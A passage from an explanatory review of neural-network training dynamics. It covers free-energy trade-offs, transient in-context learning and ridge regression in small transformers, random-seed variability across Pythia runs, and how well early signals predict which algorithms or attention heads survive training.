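The free-energy formula follows from this volume. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each setting by $e^{-n\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss, so only settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum, $L$, contribute much. Their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, so the region's total weight is roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. The free energy is the negative logarithm of this weight, $nL+\lambda\ln n$.

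Because $n$ grows faster than $\ln n$, a simple solution can be favoured at small $n$ and a more complex one at large $n$. This would happen, for example, if the simple solution had a loss of 0.010 and $\lambda=10$, and the complex one had a loss of 0.008 and $\lambda=40$.

| Samples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 192 | 448 | Simple |
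| 100,000 | 1,115 | 1,261 | Simple |
| 182,000 | 1,941 | 1,940 | Nearly equal |
| 1,000,000 | 10,138 | 8,553 | Complex |

The two are equal when $0.002\,n=30\ln n$, at about 182,000 samples. The favoured solution changes abruptly near this point. If the smaller terms that the formula leaves out cancel, the odds favour the simple solution by about 20 to 1 at 180,000 samples and the complex one by about 75 to 1 at 184,000.

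This kind of forecast needs accurate inputs. If the difference in loss were 0.001 instead of 0.002, the crossing would move to about 386,000 samples. Carroll and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by taking small random steps around a network's trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Their main argument uses estimates from fully trained networks, so it explains the outcome only after training.

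### An early winner that memorisation replaces

Carroll and colleagues used this trade-off to explain why some transformers learn a general method and then abandon it. Each training sequence contained 16 examples of a linear rule, $y=t\cdot x+\text{noise}$, and the network had to predict each $y$ from the examples before it. The hidden vector $t$, a list of eight numbers, stayed the same within a sequence and came from a fixed set of $M$ vectors. $M$ ranged from 1 to 32,768 across the main runs.

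Two methods work well on this task. Ridge regression estimates $t$ from the examples in the sequence, using least squares with a penalty on large values, and it works for vectors the network has never seen. The other method memorises the $M$ vectors and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. It has a lower loss than ridge regression on the training distribution but does worse on new vectors.

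The researchers trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps. With 128 or fewer vectors, the networks ended close to the memorising method, while with 362 or more they ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 vectors, they approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Their loss on new vectors was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 vectors and step 14,700 with 128, and rose afterwards.

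So anyone who predicted the final method from the one leading a tenth of the way through training would have been wrong with 128 vectors and right with 362. The estimates of $\lambda$ fit the proposed explanation reasonably well. For networks that memorised, $\lambda$ rose with the number of vectors and overtook the value for ridge regression at around the point where ridge regression became temporary. But it stopped rising above 32 vectors, which the researchers didn't expect. Every run also started from the same weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much the thresholds vary.

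### Why sample size is not training time

The free-energy formula describes which solution Bayesian inference favours after $n$ samples. SGD moves a single network through weight space, and its path depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and how hard it is to get from one solution to another. None of these appears in the formula's two main terms. A network can therefore stay at one solution long after Bayesian inference would favour another.

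Carroll and colleagues' results may include an example. Memorising any finite set of vectors gives a slightly lower loss than ridge regression, so the formula implies that networks should eventually switch to memorising. Yet networks trained on 362 or more vectors kept using ridge regression throughout training. The researchers consider several reasons, including too little capacity, too little training and a loss of the network's ability to change, but they don't settle on one.

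In a typical grokking experiment, the network trains on the same examples repeatedly, so the number of samples, $n$, stays constant while the solution changes. Carroll and colleagues used new sequences at every step, so samples and steps increased together. Varying the batch size could help separate them. If the number of samples determines when a network leaves ridge regression, doubling the batch size should halve the number of steps it takes, although larger batches also reduce gradient noise.

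### In-context learning that fades

An early strategy can also disappear because it shares parts with its replacement. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reused the two-layer transformers and the task from their 2024 study of induction heads, in which the network sees two labelled characters and has to label a third that matches one of them. In the 2025 version, the third could be a different image of the matching character, and each of the 12,800 character classes kept the same label throughout training.

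The network could therefore copy the label of the matching character, which is in-context learning, or use the label it learned in training. It eventually settled on a mixture of the two, constrained recall, which the paper calls "context-constrained in-weights learning". The network has learned which label belongs to the character, but can use that association only if the label appears somewhere in the sequence.

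To see which strategy dominated, the researchers swapped the two labels in test sequences. In-context learning then gives the swapped label, while constrained recall gives the original. In-context learning dominated at first. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, after which constrained recall dominated.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this transition. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as before, except in checkpoints from the very start of training. The change came from the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Tigges and colleagues found the reverse in Pythia, where heads changed function while the algorithm stayed the same. Someone could therefore correctly predict that certain heads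 will last and still be wrong about the algorithm.

The shared layer also helped in-context learning to emerge. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had ended training with constrained recall as its strategy. In a stricter test, they took that layer from networks for which in-context learning had never been useful. The layer then helped only if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training.

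Singh and colleagues summarised this in a small model with the loss

$$\big(\lVert a^*b^*c^*-abc\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*b^*c^*-dbc\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert ad\rVert^2$$

Here the tensor products $abc$ and $dbc$ stand for in-context learning and constrained recall, and the starred vectors are their targets. The strategies share $b$ and $c$, while the last term penalises keeping both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $d$ had 160 entries and $a$ had 20, so $a$ developed faster. But if $\mu$ is above zero, learning $abc$ alone leaves some loss, and $d$ eventually replaces $a$.

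The model led to a successful prediction that the faster strategy, in-context learning, would last if $\mu=0$, because it would then be as good as the slower one. To approximate this condition, the researchers used the same image for the matching character in each sequence and the character to label, which made copying easier. In-context learning then persisted in the small transformer. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer, although it had only partly faded there even with different images. The researchers made this prediction about an algorithm before the new runs, and it depended on detailed knowledge of both strategies.

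### How much depends on the random seed

Training runs with the same data and settings can still differ because of their random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) released 45 new Pythia training runs, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size had similar average accuracy on standard tests across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers.

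Individual answers varied more. From about step 10,000, runs with different seeds had a Cohen's kappa of around 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular answers, this means two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time. Two models can therefore have similar accuracy and still disagree on many questions.

The outliers were seeds 3 and 4 of Pythia-410M, the same runs in which Yao and colleagues saw the agreement circuit grow again. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for early warnings by using statistics such as the size and spread of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. They found that the two outliers went through an unusual sequence of states well before their accuracy fell.

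A regression on the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the ten Pythia-410M runs. This overstates how well it predicts, because the researchers fitted and scored it on the same runs, and five state counts can explain about 44% of the variation among ten runs by chance. The regression explained only 41% of the variation for Pythia-70M and 3% for Pythia-160M. The researchers also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps for a reliable prediction, by which point seed 3's loss spike was long over and seed 4's was about to begin.

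The random seed can also determine which rule a model learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark does run", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and gives "Does the dog that can bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that bark does run?" The question examples in training fitted both rules.

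The researchers trained models from 80 random seeds in each setting. When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models scored 100% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. Averaging across runs can hide this difference, because the mean is 70% whether every run scores 70% or 70% of runs score 100% and the rest score 0%.

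Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, after randomly reinitialising its last attention layer and output layer and training it further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data, some of the 80 runs scored near zero because the model didn't answer in a valid format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The general training loss showed no such split. A larger version of the model learned the format in every run. When the outcome depends on the random seed in this way, the best forecast before training is a probability, which takes many runs to test.

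### Behaviours, algorithms and components

None of the main predictors meets all four requirements for a fair test:

| Predictor | Structure | Moment of prediction | Comparison with a base rate | Test on unseen runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial signal (Ding and colleagues) | Frequencies in modular addition | By step 4 | Unclear for the classifier | New runs confirmed the effect of changing the signal, but not the classifier |
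| Early membership (Xu) | Induction heads | 0.3–2% of training | Better than random picks, but many heads drop out | No, one run per model |
| Weight-norm efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | General or memorised solution | Before training on a smaller dataset | None given | Yes, on small tasks |
| Local learning coefficient (Carroll and colleagues) | General or memorised solution | After training | None given | No |
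| Basin stability (Frankle and colleagues) | Shared basin, not a circuit | After two copies finish training | Not applicable | Not used as a forecast |

Predictions of behaviour are the best supported, at least for common abilities in models similar to those already trained. For example, all ten Pythia-410M runs learned subject-verb agreement early, so another run with the same settings would probably do so too. Zhao and colleagues' results show that such predictions are less reliable when the test differs from the training data.

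The evidence that researchers can predict which algorithm will survive comes mainly from small tasks where they already understand the competing solutions. They can change a factor that should favour one solution, such as the size of the dataset or the similarity of the examples, and check in new runs whether that solution survives. When researchers don't understand the competing solutions, they can't rely on early dominance alone, because an algorithm that dominates early in training may later be replaced.

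Forecasts of which particular components will survive are the weakest. The simplest rule is that the leading head will keep its lead. For the heads that carry subject-verb agreement, this rule would have been right in four of the ten Pythia-410M runs if applied at step 2,000, far better than choosing one of the model's 384 heads at random. A new predictor should have to beat this rule. Researchers could develop one on five of the runs and test it at step 2,000 on the other five, although with so few runs they could detect only a large improvement.
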